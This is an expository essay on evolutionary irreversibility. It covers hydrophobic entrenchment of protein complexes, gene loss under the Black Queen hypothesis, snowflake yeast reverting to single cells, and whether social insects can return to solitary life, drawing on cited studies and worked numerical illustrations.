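Many proteins work as pairs or larger complexes, even where a single copy could do the job. *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes* (Hochberg, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains how such a pair can become permanent. Because a protein is surrounded by water, water-repellent amino acids on its surface make it less stable and more likely to clump with others, so selection normally removes them. Where two proteins press together, however, water cannot reach the surface, and these amino acids do no harm. Mutation tends to produce them, so they accumulate there until neither protein can safely separate from the other.

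The team reconstructed ancestors of the receptors for steroid hormones. One ancestral receptor formed pairs through a surface that evolution has preserved for hundreds of millions of years. Pairing through that surface did not detectably contribute to the receptor's function, but exposing the surface to water made the protein less stable and caused it to clump. To see whether the pattern was general, the team estimated how water-repellent such surfaces would become through mutation alone, partly from 200 simulations based on mutation patterns in mice, yeast and two bacteria. Most of the hundreds of complex-forming protein families in a database showed signs of this kind of entrenchment.

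A later receptor in the same family did return to working singly. It had acquired an extra tail that covers the water-repellent patch. When the team removed the tail, the proteins did not pair up again. The receptor had come to depend on the tail instead of a partner, much as a lineage can replace an entrenched feature once something else does that feature's job.

*An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* (2023) tested the idea on complexes made of identical proteins. In a significant fraction of them, forming a complex probably did not contribute to biochemical function. Yet among proteins that bind their target with a single copy, and so have less obvious need of a partner, 74.3% of the larger contact surfaces were conserved to some degree. Selection may preserve these surfaces mainly because they keep the proteins correctly assembled and their water-repellent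 parts covered. A biologist therefore cannot conclude that a connection makes the whole work better just because it is conserved.

The same analysis found that the mix of amino acids in these surfaces differs from what mutation alone would produce, so selection also shapes them. Complexes may also have benefits that a test of biochemical function would miss. *Cellular location shapes quaternary structure of enzymes* (2024) lists the regulation of osmotic pressure as one possible benefit and describes the relative importance of adaptation and chance as still unclear.

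### When losing a gene pays

Unlike a protein in a complex, a cell can leave and found its own lineage. In 2012 the microbiologists Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser proposed that selection itself often makes cells dependent on their neighbors. They called this the Black Queen hypothesis, after the queen of spades, which players of the card game Hearts try to avoid. Their original example was *Prochlorococcus*, a tiny photosynthetic bacterium of the open ocean. It has lost the gene for catalase, an enzyme that breaks down harmful hydrogen peroxide, and it survives because other microbes remove the peroxide from the surrounding water.

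The hypothesis concerns functions that use up a cell's resources and are leaky, meaning that some of the benefit unavoidably reaches other cells. Suppose making a substance reduces a cell's growth by 5%. A cell without the gene avoids that reduction, but its growth falls by 20% if no nearby cell makes the substance, and by proportionally less as more of its neighbors make it.

| Share of cells that make the substance | Growth of a cell that makes it | Growth of a cell that does not |
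|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In this illustration, cells without the gene benefit at each step as they spread, until they make up a quarter of the population. Every cell then grows at 0.95, the same rate as when all of them made the substance, but a quarter of them can no longer do well alone.

Selection drives the loss here, whereas under constructive neutral evolution it spreads by chance. In their Gray Queen hypothesis, Brunet and Doolittle argue that chance alone could produce similar communities. Neither version requires cooperation. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* (2024) describes the suppliers as passive helpers, whose function need not have evolved to benefit the cells that use it.

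If a community has several leaky functions, one lineage is unlikely to keep all of them. Different lineages can then lose different genes and come to depend on each other. But the spread of cells that have lost a gene need not lead to stable coexistence with cells that still have it (*Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, 2017).

Experiments support parts of the hypothesis. *Copy-number changes in evolution* (2013) reports that a surprisingly high proportion of deletions in the bacterium *Salmonella* increased its growth rate in the laboratory. In *Methylobacterium*, repeated gene loss was beneficial, though not because the genome became shorter. *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis* (2024) reports that Black Queen dynamics have since evolved in the laboratory.

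A more direct test shows that whether cells benefit from losing a function depends on how much their neighbors leak. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (2026) combined a mathematical model with microscope images of single *Escherichia coli* cells, some of which could not make an amino acid and had to get it from normal neighbors. These mutants grew poorly because their neighbors leaked too little, and they grew even less in clusters, where they depleted the leaked amino acid. They outgrew normal cells only if the experimenters added amino acids or if leakage exceeded a threshold. Genes for making amino acids may therefore be harder to lose this way than the hypothesis suggests, at least where cells stay in place and have no other source of amino acids.

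The clustering result is especially relevant to bodies that grow from one cell. In snowflake yeast, a whole cluster can descend from one mutant. If that mutant had lost the gene for making a nutrient, no cell in the cluster can supply it. Dependence on others for a nutrient is therefore more likely to last in communities of different lineages. In a cluster of identical cells, neighbors must be able to mask the mutation even when they carry it too. The paired receptors meet this condition because each covers the other's water-repellent surface, although both have the same mutations. For cells, an equivalent might be a weakened outer wall that does no harm as long as other cells surround it.

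### Bacteria that live inside insect cells

Some of the most extreme gene losses have occurred in bacteria that live inside insects. *Buchnera*, which lives in specialized cells of aphids, supplies amino acids that are scarce in the plant sap its host eats. Its genome has about 640,000 letters, compared with about 4.6 million in its relative *E. coli*. It has lost many genes that a free-living bacterium needs, and it cannot live outside its host.

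The Black Queen hypothesis can explain some of these losses, but small population size is another possible explanation. An aphid passes only a limited number of bacteria to each offspring, so chance strongly influences which variants survive. Mutations that damage a gene can therefore spread even if they are slightly harmful. The least damaged genomes can also disappear by chance, and they are unlikely to re-form because the bacteria have little opportunity to exchange DNA with others. Geneticists call this process Muller's ratchet. Once a gene has stopped working, deletions can remove it.

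*Prochlorococcus* also has a small genome, but it lives in vast populations in which selection is very effective. Brunet and Doolittle say it is unresolved whether selection favors smaller genomes or merely fails to prevent gene loss. The answer may differ between the two bacteria. We can't tell from genome size alone whether losing the genes was an advantage, an accident with no effect, or a slow decline.

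Such dependence can even hold together partners that harm each other. Brunet and Doolittle cite a proposal by Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov that one of the partners that gave rise to mitochondria may have been a parasite. The partnership could still have become stable if one essential bacterial gene moved to the host's genome and the host lost a function that the bacterium supplied. Neither could then have survived without the other, even if both had been better off before they met.

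### What keeps dependence from growing

Maintaining an extra part usually lowers fitness, and selection removes slightly harmful mutations more effectively in large populations. Stoltzfus uses the standard criterion that a mutation is effectively neutral if its effect on fitness is much smaller than 1/*N*, where *N* is the effective population size, a measure of how strongly chance affects the population. If a new dependence lowers fitness by one part in a million, it is about 99% as likely as a mutation with no effect to take over a population of 10,000. In a population of ten million, it is about 24 million times less likely to take over than a mutation with no effect. Accidental dependence should therefore build up more easily in animals and plants than in most free-living bacteria. A large population does not prevent Black Queen losses in this way, because selection favors those losses.

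Once A depends on B, removing B destroys A's function, however burdensome B is. A population would first have to repair A, and the repair would not reduce the burden until B was lost. Selection therefore may not simplify such a mechanism, although a commentary on Gray and colleagues' paper in The Evolution and Medicine Review predicts that it will eventually simplify any mechanism whose complexity is a burden. That outcome is likely when a less burdensome version is only one mutation away.

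Bacteria can also regain a lost function by taking up genes from other bacteria. A single transfer can restore a gene that ordinary mutation could not rebuild. In the earlier illustration, if transfer made regaining a function as frequent as losing it, the dependent share would fall from 99% to 50%. Brunet and Doolittle add that when a shared substance becomes scarce, the advantage of regaining the gene rises, which can compensate for the rarity of transfers. Gene transfer helps bacteria in a mixed community much more than those sealed inside an insect's cells.

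A cell can also need neighbors without needing one particular collective. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* (2025) finds that competing photosynthetic microbes can also protect *Prochlorococcus* from peroxide, a role biologists had attributed to other kinds of bacteria. *Prochlorococcus* can therefore leave one set of neighbors and live among another, as long as some of the new neighbors remove the peroxide. *E. coli* mutants that cannot make an amino acid need no neighbors if the medium contains it.

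An experimenter can tell these cases apart by giving an isolated cell the missing substance or unrelated partners that supply it. If either restores growth, the cell has lost an ability but is not tied to its old partners. *Buchnera* depends much more specifically on its host, which provides nutrients, a place to live and a route into the next generation. A mitochondrion is tied even more closely to its cell, because many of the genes for its proteins are now in the cell's nucleus.

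## Returns to single-celled life in the laboratory and in nature

A bacterium like *Buchnera* has lost too many genes to live outside its insect host. In most clusters that evolved recently, the cells have lost far less and can live alone again as soon as a mutation separates them. Whether the separated cells then take over the population depends on how much fitness a cell gives up by staying in the group.

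### What grouping costs

Without selection for fast sinking, snowflake yeast clusters are about 10% less fit than single cells. *Pseudomonas* mats are about 20% less fit where cells gain nothing from colonizing the surface. Libby and colleagues cite both differences as evidence that young groups are at risk of reverting to single cells. They suggest that the yeast clusters grow slowly because nutrients diffuse poorly into them.

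Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano (2018), in *The Cost of Being Big*, showed that how much clustering reduces yeast's fitness also depends on where the yeast grows. They took one clustered strain from each of five populations that had evolved under 60 days of selection for sinking. Each strain competed against its single-celled ancestor for three days, either in shaken liquid or on agar, a nutrient gel. The clusters were about 10% less fit than their ancestor in liquid and about 20% less fit on agar.

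In liquid, the clustered strain that the team examined most closely grew more slowly than its ancestor. Its maximum growth rate was about 12% lower, and it needed twice the nutrient concentration to reach half its maximum rate. Cells in the middle of a cluster have little room and receive little food. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano illustrated this with a sphere in which only the outermost 7.5 micrometers can grow. By their formula, about 88% of a sphere with a radius of 15 micrometers is growing, but only 58% of one with a radius of 30 micrometers. When they ranked the five strains by the estimated share of growing cells, the order matched the strains' ranking by fitness in liquid. Chance alone would produce that match once in 120 times.

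On agar, clusters and single cells grew at similar rates, yet the clusters did even worse in competition, apparently because of how the cells spread out. In the team's simulations, 25,000 single cells scattered independently over a surface, while the same number of cells, grouped 146 to a cluster, landed as only about 171 clusters. A cluster outcompetes any single cell that lands on the same patch because it starts with more cells, but it soon exhausts the food there, and single cells reach far more of the food elsewhere.

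In the simulations, the disadvantage of clusters increased with their size, though less steeply once they were already large. It shrank when the surface was so crowded that single cells also had to compete with one another, and when cells could spread to neighboring patches early. Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano suggest that poor dispersal was a barrier to multicellular life on land. Many groups that evolved there, including the fruiting bodies of slime molds, are dispersal structures that form when separate cells gather.

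The disadvantages of clustering depend on the yeast strain and its environment. Ducrocq and colleagues found almost none with a different strain and medium. Clumping can even help under stress, since some naturally clumping yeast survives freezing, hydrogen peroxide and alcohol better than single-celled yeast derived from it.

### Reversion on agar and in liquid

To see whether these disadvantages would make the five clustered strains revert to single cells, Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano let them evolve without selection for sinking. They kept three lines of each strain on agar and three in liquid, for 15 lines in each environment. Every day for 30 days, they transferred a two-hundredth of each population to fresh food. On agar, this meant washing the cells off the surface and spreading them on a new plate.

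After four days, single cells were the majority in most of the agar lines. That early figure is hard to interpret because the team identified single cells by size, and clusters also shed small pieces that later grow into new clusters. At the start, 10 to 30% of individuals already had only one to three cells. The result after 17 days is more convincing. Single cells dominated most lines, and those the team isolated stayed single as they multiplied. All the agar populations reverted to mostly single cells, with some very small clusters, in about two weeks.

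The populations grown in liquid hardly changed in the first 14 days. Their clusters gradually became smaller, but the populations were still mostly multicellular after 30 days. Ratcliff told the team that clusters still dominated after 160 days in similar experiments.

The difference in cost explains only part of this contrast. Suppose one cell in a million is a revertant at the start and the costs stay constant. With 200-fold growth each day, revertants would make up half the population after about 11 days on agar and about 24 days in liquid. The agar result fits this estimate, but single cells were still rare in liquid after 30 days.

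In Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano's explanation, the disadvantage of clustering in liquid disappears as clusters shrink. Once a cluster is small enough for all its cells to grow, a cell gains nothing more by separating completely. The liquid populations therefore provide no evidence of a ratchet. They came from the same strains that reverted on agar, so their cells could still return to solitary life.

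Small clusters also lasted on agar, though probably only for a while. Single cells had such a slight advantage over clusters covering less than 405 square micrometers that they would need about 35 daily transfers to go from half of the population to all of it, and the experiment ended after 30.

These reversions did not depend on cheating, since the cells of a snowflake cluster are genetically almost identical.

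In a follow-up, *Adaptation, chance, and history in experimental evolution reversals to unicellularity*, every line again reverted rapidly when selection against clusters was strong. Adding some selection in favor of clusters barely slowed the process. Experiments like this can separate the effects of chance and history. Lines that start from the same strain differ only through chance events, such as which mutation appears first, whereas consistent differences between strains reflect their earlier evolution. Chance and history both affected how quickly the lines reverted and what form the reversion took.

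### What revertants keep from their time in groups

Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano tracked cluster size but not the mutations that broke the clusters up. Later studies of the revertants offer some clues to the genetics. The yeast in these experiments carries two copies of each gene. *Historical effects during experimental evolution of multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2025) reports that some revertants produced clusters again after selfing, in which a lineage mates with itself and reshuffles its gene copies. These revertants must have kept gene versions that cause clustering.

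This pattern could arise if a mutation repaired one of two broken copies of *ACE2*, the gene whose loss causes snowflake clusters. The working copy would be enough to separate the cells, but about a quarter of the offspring from selfing would inherit two broken copies. A mutation in another gene that masks the original defect could have a similar effect. In an experiment with naturally clumping yeast strains, researchers repeatedly propagated the cells left floating after the larger clumps had sunk, and single-celled yeast evolved, mainly through mutations in a different gene, *AMN1*.

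The revertants that produced clusters through selfing also evolved clusters quickly when selection for sinking resumed. Khey (2022), in *Genotypic and Phenotypic Evolution in Experimental Microbial Populations*, found that revertants generally became multicellular faster than the original single-celled yeast had. The time this took was similar among replicates of the same lineage but differed between lineages. One locus controlled clustering after the first round of selection, while several did after the second. One revertant could develop differently in different conditions, but this flexibility came with a trade-off and barely improved under further selection.

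These findings bear on Dollo's law, the best-known claim that evolution is irreversible. *Challenging and redefining Dollo’s law of evolution* traces it to the paleontologist Louis Dollo, who wrote more than 130 years ago that "an organism never returns exactly to a former state". George Gaylord Simpson's later version is that evolution cannot be reversed and that lost structures cannot reappear.

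According to the follow-up study, repeated returns to single-celled life undermine the generality of Dollo's law. These returns are evidence against the claim that evolution never reverses, but they are consistent with Dollo's own wording because the revertants differed from their single-celled ancestors. They formed clusters again more readily, which was a lasting effect of their time in groups.

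The rapid return of clusters is weak evidence against Simpson's version because a snowflake cluster is a simple structure. According to *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits*, how reversible a change is depends partly on its size and age. To recover a complex trait in its original form, evolution would have to retrace many steps. A yeast cluster can arise in one step and, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, in as little as seven days.

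### Whether older groups revert less

If a ratchet is operating, a lineage that has lived in groups for longer should revert less readily. The agar experiment couldn't show this because all five strains had spent the same 60 days under selection for sinking. The disadvantages of 10 and 20% don't show it either, because Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano measured them against the original single-celled ancestor, which had never acquired traits suited to group life. A revertant would still carry such traits, perhaps including the high rate of cell death that evolved in snowflake yeast, so its advantage over the clusters could be smaller than the ancestor's.

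*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* describes a 24-week experiment with snowflake yeast, lasting about 700 generations. By the end, the yeast had a 5.5% advantage over its clustered ancestor during growth and a 28% advantage during selection for sinking. Neither figure shows how a single cell with the same mutations would perform. The growth mutations might benefit a single cell just as much, in which case they would not help keep the yeast in clusters.

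Larger size could even work against a ratchet. As clusters grow, more of their cells lack space and food, so a cell might gain more by leaving the larger clusters of an old lineage than the smaller clusters of a young one. Snowflake yeast in the longest-running experiments also went from two chromosome sets to four. Yeast with four sets usually returns to two in the laboratory, but these lines kept all four because the extra sets made their cells, and therefore their clusters, larger. That advantage depends on continued selection for size, so keeping the extra sets does not show that the clusters would persist without such selection.

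A decisive test would compare clusters of different ages from the same lineage. Researchers could freeze samples during an experiment, then revive clusters from, say, the second, tenth and twentieth months and see how readily each reverts to single cells. They would need to measure separately how often revertants arise and how well they survive and reproduce, because the number of single cells in a population depends on both.

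To measure how often single-celled revertants arise, an experimenter could grow 100 small cultures from one cluster, each with ten million cell divisions, and count the cultures that contain no revertants. If 37 had none, the average would be about one reversion mutation per culture, since e⁻¹ is about 0.37, or about one per ten million divisions. Because this method counts cultures rather than revertants, the estimate doesn't rise just because some revertants multiply quickly.

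To measure fitness, the experimenter would take several independent revertants from clusters of each age. Each would compete against the clusters it came from and against the original single-celled yeast, both with and without selection for sinking. The table shows what different explanations predict as the clusters get older. Its last two columns are for competition without selection for sinking.

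| What happens as the clusters age | How often revertants arise | Revertant's advantage over its parent cluster | Revertant's fitness compared with the original single cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits that help in groups but harm lone cells accumulate (type 1 ratchet) | unchanged | shrinks | falls |
| Reversion comes to require more mutations (type 2 ratchet) | less often | unchanged | unchanged |
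| Clusters improve in ways that neither help nor harm lone cells | unchanged | shrinks | unchanged |
| Clusters become larger and grow more slowly | unchanged | grows | unchanged |

More than one of these changes could happen at once. A quicker test would restore *ACE2* in clusters of different ages and compete the resulting single cells, but it would measure the fitness of only one kind of revertant and would not show how often revertants arise.

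### Losses in nature

Baker's yeast probably has multicellular ancestors. Many fungi grow as filaments, long threads of connected cells, and mycologists infer that yeasts evolved from such fungi several times. Baker's yeast can still form pseudohyphae, chains of cells that stay attached. It could therefore evolve clusters easily in the laboratory partly because of traits inherited from its multicellular ancestors.

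Clusters can also evolve without multicellular ancestry, however. Ratcliff, Herron and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evolution of an alternating uni- and multicellular life cycle*, obtained them from the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, which has never had a multicellular ancestor. The algal clusters reproduce by releasing single swimming cells, which maximizes the number of offspring per cluster. According to Conlin's comparison of life cycles, traits that harm single cells should accumulate less easily in these algae than in snowflake yeast, whose clusters break into smaller clusters. Comparing the two organisms would therefore help test the ratchet.

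Cyanobacteria, the photosynthetic bacteria that include *Prochlorococcus*, may be another natural case. Some live as filaments and others as single cells. Libby and colleagues date the earliest multicellular forms to between 2.25 and 2.45 billion years ago, and some of today's single-celled species possibly descend from multicellular ancestors. Any bodies they lost were simple, since according to *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria*, bacteria presumably never evolved forms with more than three cell types.

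Biologists infer such losses from family trees, which they usually build from DNA. Suppose the closest, second-closest and third-closest relatives of a single-celled species are all multicellular, each on a separate branch. If the common ancestor of all four was multicellular, a single loss explains the pattern. If all their shared ancestors were single-celled, multicellularity must have arisen three times. In the simplest method, biologists choose the history with the fewest changes, which here is the one with a single loss.

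Counting changes this way treats gains and losses as equally likely. If a gain had a one in ten chance of happening on each branch, three gains would have a one in a thousand chance, and a loss less likely than that would no longer be the better explanation. But a biologist who assumes that multicellularity is hard to lose will infer fewer losses, and cannot then cite the small number of losses as evidence for that assumption. Statistical models can avoid this circularity by estimating the rates of gain and loss from the tree.

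Even these estimates can be badly wrong if multicellularity affects how often species split or die out. The simpler models assume that it doesn't. Suppose there are ten multicellular species at first, every multicellular species has a 1% chance per million years of becoming single-celled, and multicellularity never evolves again. Not counting these losses, the number of multicellular species grows by 2% per million years, because new species form faster than old ones die out. After 100 million years, about 17 losses have occurred and about 27 multicellular species remain. The number of single-celled species depends on how often they split and die out after each loss.

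| Growth in single-celled species per million years, not counting new losses | Single-celled species after 100 million years | Share of all species |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 801 | 97% |
| 2% | 47 | 63% |
| −10% | 2 or 3 | 8% |

The rate of loss is the same in every row. In the first row, nearly all living species are single-celled, so a model that ignored the difference in growth could easily yield a single-celled common ancestor, with multicellularity arising later in a few branches. In the last row, most of the 17 losses left no living descendants, so losses would seem much rarer than they were. Trees can therefore look similar whether multicellularity is rarely lost or is often lost by lineages that soon die out.

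Comparing known gains of multicellularity with known losses is a less reliable measure of irreversibility if some lineages that returned to single-celled life went extinct and were never counted. The number of gains is also uncertain. Libby and colleagues count at least 25 origins, while *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* cites more than 50. O'Malley's finding that returns are fewer than origins may still be right, but uncounted extinctions could explain some of the difference.

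More elaborate models estimate how often each form produces new species and goes extinct, along with how often the trait is gained and lost. They work best with large trees in which the trait has changed many times. They can still mislead if another trait causes the difference in rates. For example, single-celled species might multiply because they moved into a new habitat, not because they were single-celled. Extinction rates are especially hard to estimate from living species alone, so fossils are valuable where they exist. The same difficulties affect counts of insects that gave up social life.

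To infer a ratchet from an evolutionary tree, biologists would also have to show that the rate of loss falls as multicellular lineages age. A low but constant rate would mean only that multicellularity has always been hard to lose. The date of each loss therefore matters. If single-celled cyanobacteria evolved from filaments soon after filaments first appeared, a ratchet would have had little time to act. A loss after a billion years of multicellular life would show that no ratchet had made reversion impossible in that lineage, though one could still have made it unlikely.

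## Insect castes and the return to solitary life

Family trees suggest that sweat bees gave up colony life about a dozen times. Biologists know of no ant, honeybee or higher termite that did so, although ants and termites have lived in colonies for at least 65 million years. These insects are eusocial, meaning that generations overlap in a colony and workers raise the young of other members. Eusocial species differ in how committed workers are to that role. A sweat bee worker can still become a breeder, but a honeybee worker's body commits her to working for life.

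### The point of no return

The biologist Edward O. Wilson suggested in the early 1970s that a complex insect society might become unable to return to a simpler way of life, because many of its traits had evolved to fit together. In 2005 he and Bert Hölldobler described a "point of no return", beyond which going back is "impossible, or at least difficult and uncommon". They tentatively placed it at the stage when workers first differ anatomically from queens. Chenoweth, Tierney and colleagues (2007), in *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions*, object that this hypothesis includes no mechanism that would prevent a return, which makes it hard to refute.

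Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, place the irreversible step more exactly, at the stage where every member of the colony becomes either a breeder or an unmated helper for life. No member can then do everything that solitary life requires. Ants, higher termites, honeybees, stingless bees, bumblebees and vespine wasps (yellowjackets and hornets) have all reached this stage. In Boomsma and Gawne's account, the two earlier changes are reversible. First, some females specialize in founding nests and breeding. Then some of the offspring become helpers with permanently reduced fertility, such as the soldiers of lower termites, while others can still breed.

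Boomsma and Gawne suggest why a return to solitary life would be hard. Castes that differ for life need separate developmental pathways, and evolving those pathways requires rewiring many genes. Members of a colony without such castes can change roles much faster. In paper wasps, for example, lower-ranking females keep dormant ovaries and can replace a dominant breeder who disappears.

Other biologists place the point of no return elsewhere. *Modeling evolutionary transitions in social insects* describes early ant societies in which wingless workers could still mate and lay eggs of both sexes. It places this point later, when the workers' capacity to reproduce declined. Bernadou, Kramer and Korb (2021), in *Major Evolutionary Transitions in Social Insects, the Importance of Worker Sterility*, treat worker sterility as the decisive criterion.

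These criteria can conflict because a female may lose the ability to mate but still lay eggs. In ants, bees and wasps, unfertilized eggs normally become males. An unmated worker may therefore have sons, but sons do not build nests or raise young, so she cannot normally found a lineage. Losing the ability to mate matters less in the few ant species whose unfertilized eggs develop into daughters.

Boomsma and Gawne also make irreversibility part of their definition of a major evolutionary transition. By that definition, a lineage that returned to solitary life never made such a transition, so the claim that these transitions are irreversible could never be wrong. To test the claim, biologists have to identify committed castes by anatomy and mating before they look for returns to solitary life.

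### What a founding female can still do

Even if every worker is committed for life, a breeder could begin a return to solitary living. The table therefore lists separately what workers and breeders can do. It includes the allodapine bees, which are related to carpenter bees and raise their young in open tunnels.

| | Can a worker mate? | Can breeders start a nest without workers? | Known returns to solitary life |
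|---|---|---|---|
| Sweat bees | yes | yes | about a dozen |
| Allodapine bees | yes, in nearly all species | yes | none |
| Bumblebees | no | yes | none |
| Most ants | no | yes, in many species | none |
| Higher termites | no | yes, as a pair | none |
| Honeybees and stingless bees | no | no | none |

A honeybee queen specializes in laying eggs and cannot start a nest without a swarm of workers. Neither queens nor workers can live alone, so honeybees would need to regain several abilities at once to return to solitary life.

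Many ant queens have kept much more. Some seal themselves in and feed their first young from body reserves. Brassard and Kwapich (2026), in *Novel Worker‐Like Behavior Observed in Gynes of the Social Parasite Tetramorium microgyna*, cite measurements of fat making up as much as 61% of a founding queen's weight. Chenoweth and colleagues point out that in other species the queen leaves the nest to find food and raises her first brood alone.

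Such a queen already does most of what a solitary mother does, but her first daughters are workers. A solitary lineage would need daughters that mate, disperse and found their own nests, and the mother would have to find enough food to raise them without help. This would still be a smaller change than making a worker or a honeybee queen independent again. Testing only ant workers would not reveal this possibility, just as testing a specialized cell may not reveal what its lineage can still do.

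Orchid bees, many of which nest alone, come closest to an exception. *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees* infers that the common ancestor of orchid bees, bumblebees, stingless bees and honeybees was eusocial, which would mean that orchid bees lost eusociality. But that ancestor probably had no physically distinct castes, because honeybees and stingless bees appear to have evolved theirs separately. The loss would therefore have come before the point of no return. If eusociality instead arose more than once in this group, orchid bees may never have had it.

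### How often sweat bees gave up colony life

A sweat bee colony usually has one queen and two to twelve workers, and every adult female can mate and reproduce. The founder works alone until her daughters mature and begin to help. Some species produce both solitary nests and colonies. A return to solitary life may therefore require little more than daughters leaving the nest.

Chenoweth and colleagues give the 2007 count as three gains of eusociality, about 20 to 22 million years ago, and as many as twelve losses. More recent studies count two gains and about a dozen losses. The number of gains fell because biologists revised the family tree. The older count gave the genera *Halictus* and *Lasioglossum* separate origins, but the newer one traces both to a single eusocial ancestor. The other gain was in a separate branch, the Augochlorini.

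Moving a gain back to an earlier ancestor can increase the number of losses, because every solitary branch descended from that ancestor must then have lost eusociality. *Convergent and complementary selection shaped gains and losses of eusociality* (Jones, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) gives the newer figures but cites different studies for gains and losses, so the dozen losses may not have been recounted on the revised tree. Unequal extinction rates can also distort such counts, as they can for multicellular species.

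Jones and colleagues looked for traces of these changes in the genomes of 19 bee species. They assembled 15 of the genomes from scratch, improved two and took two from earlier work. The sample covered both gains and six of the losses. It also included relatives that had never been eusocial and four species with both kinds of nest. The team did not assign those four to either group in its tests of selection.

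The tests compare the rate at which a gene accumulates mutations that change its protein with the rate for mutations that do not. Protein-changing mutations usually accumulate more slowly because selection removes most of them. If selection on the gene relaxes, the ratio of the first rate to the second moves toward 1. A ratio above 1 at some positions in the gene suggests positive selection, meaning that selection favored new versions of the protein.

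In lineages that had returned to solitary life, 443 genes showed relaxed selection, compared with 305 in lineages that were still eusocial. After a return to solitary life, recently evolved genes were more likely than old ones to show relaxed selection. Another 34 genes were under stronger selection in eusocial species and relaxed selection in species that had returned to solitary life, which suggests that these genes help maintain colony life.

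The origins of eusociality showed a different pattern. Jones and colleagues found positive selection on 309 genes at the origin in the Augochlorini and on 62 at the other origin, with only nine genes in both sets. Four of those nine also showed relaxed selection after eusociality was lost, and two of the four encode proteins that carry juvenile hormone, which regulates development and reproduction in insects.

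Jones and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence of trade-offs, in which genes that help maintain a colony also have harmful effects. But relaxed selection alone does not establish harm, because a gene that is useful only in a colony would show relaxed selection in a solitary bee whether it harmed her or did nothing. Only a gene that harmed her would contribute to a type 1 ratchet.

If returning to solitary life always required the same repairs, the repaired genes should show positive selection in every lineage that returned. The team found no gene under positive selection on all six branches, but each lineage could have repaired different genes. Because all six lineages had returned successfully, the comparison cannot show how often revertants appeared and died out.

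### Bees that can nest alone but stay social

Chenoweth and colleagues date the origin of social life in allodapine bees to at least 40 million years ago and find no loss of it since. Yet nearly all the females can nest and breed alone, and a nest rarely holds more than ten of them. These bees are evidence that a society can last tens of millions of years without committed castes.

One African species, *Halterapis nigrinervis*, had seemed to be solitary, but the evidence came from only eleven nests. The team collected 52 more and found that 28 of them had more than one female, and that these nests were more likely to contain young. Nests with one, two and three females held an average of 0.75, 2.13 and 2.50 young. That is about 0.75, 1.07 and 0.83 young per female, so the largest difference was between having no companion and having one. Within a nest, larger females also tended to have larger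 ovaries, a sign of a reproductive hierarchy.

The counts show that the species is social, which removes the only apparent case of an allodapine returning to solitary life. The nests came from one area over four days, and the counts do not prove that the second female caused the difference.

Chenoweth and colleagues attribute the absence of losses to the way these bees raise their young. Allodapine larvae lie together in an open tunnel and need regular feeding. Predators can reach them whenever a lone mother leaves to find food, and if she dies, the larvae starve. A second female can guard the nest and finish raising the young if the mother dies. Nearly all sweat bees instead seal each egg in a cell with all the food it will need, so the young have some protection while the mother is away and can survive her death.

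Climate is an unlikely explanation, because allodapines live in deserts, savannas, rainforests and cool mountain regions. But other changes could have accumulated over 40 million years. A female that can nest alone may still be worse at it than her solitary ancestors were, and comparing modern nests cannot rule that out.

### Ants that lost their workers

Some ant species have no workers, and all of them are parasites. According to *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites*, these species, called inquilines, live in the colonies of other ants and depend on them for food, shelter and care of their young. A family tree that recorded only the presence of workers might wrongly count them as returns to solitary life. Inquiline queens usually leave the host queen alive because she produces the workers that raise their offspring.

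Ants have lost the worker caste more than once and by more than one route. Heinze, Buschinger and colleagues (2015), in *Multiple Convergent Origins of Workerlessness and Inbreeding*, report that it disappeared at least three times in a genus where many species have workers that steal young from other colonies to increase their workforce. Among the leaf-cutting ants, *Novel Insights Into the Life History, Taxonomy, Host Use, and Biogeography* lists two inquilines that still produce workers and two that do not. A species can therefore become dependent on a host before it stops producing workers.

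The genomes of such species also show no sign of restored independence. *Relaxed selection underlies genome erosion in socially parasitic ant species* compared three leaf-cutting ant parasites with their free-living hosts. The parasites shared some gene losses, particularly of genes for smell receptors, which fits their reduced social behavior. The study attributes the losses to relaxed selection and very small populations, and compares them to gene losses in bacteria that live inside other organisms' cells.

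A discovery from 2026 fits the same pattern. *A parasitic, parthenogenetic ant with only queens and without workers or males* reports that *Temnothorax kinomurai* is the first ant known to consist entirely of queens. The queens reproduce without mating, which removes one obstacle to living alone, but they still need a host's workers.

Brassard and Kwapich watched young queens of another workerless parasite, *Tetramorium microgyna*, carry soil out of a host nest alongside the host's workers. The three queens they dissected had never mated and had little or no body fat. They think the digging is probably left over from a non-parasitic ancestor, although the supposed parasites might be unusually small queens of the host species. A queen that can still dig has kept one worker task, but raising young alone requires much more. She would count as a revertant only if she could produce breeding offspring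 without workers of her own or of a host.

No ant lineage in these studies has returned to solitary life. The same claim for honeybees and higher termites rests on Boomsma and Gawne's 2018 review.

### Castes or ecology

Committed castes could make a return to solitary life impossible or very unlikely. Alternatively, a return could still be possible, but colony life might remain so advantageous that solitary revertants never spread. The best-developed version of this second, ecological explanation is based on how the young are raised. The next table sorts the groups by both factors.

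| | Young sealed in cells with their food | Young in open nests or cells |
|---|---|---|
| Workers can still become breeders | Sweat bees: about a dozen losses | Allodapine bees: no known loss |
| Workers committed for life | Stingless bees: no known loss | Ants, vespine wasps and higher termites: no known loss |

Only sweat bees face neither obstacle to solitary life, committed castes or vulnerable young, and only they show repeated losses of social living. Vulnerable young may be enough to keep allodapines social without committed castes. Stingless bees don't have vulnerable young, so their committed castes may be enough to keep them social, although their queens' need for a swarm could be what holds them in colonies.

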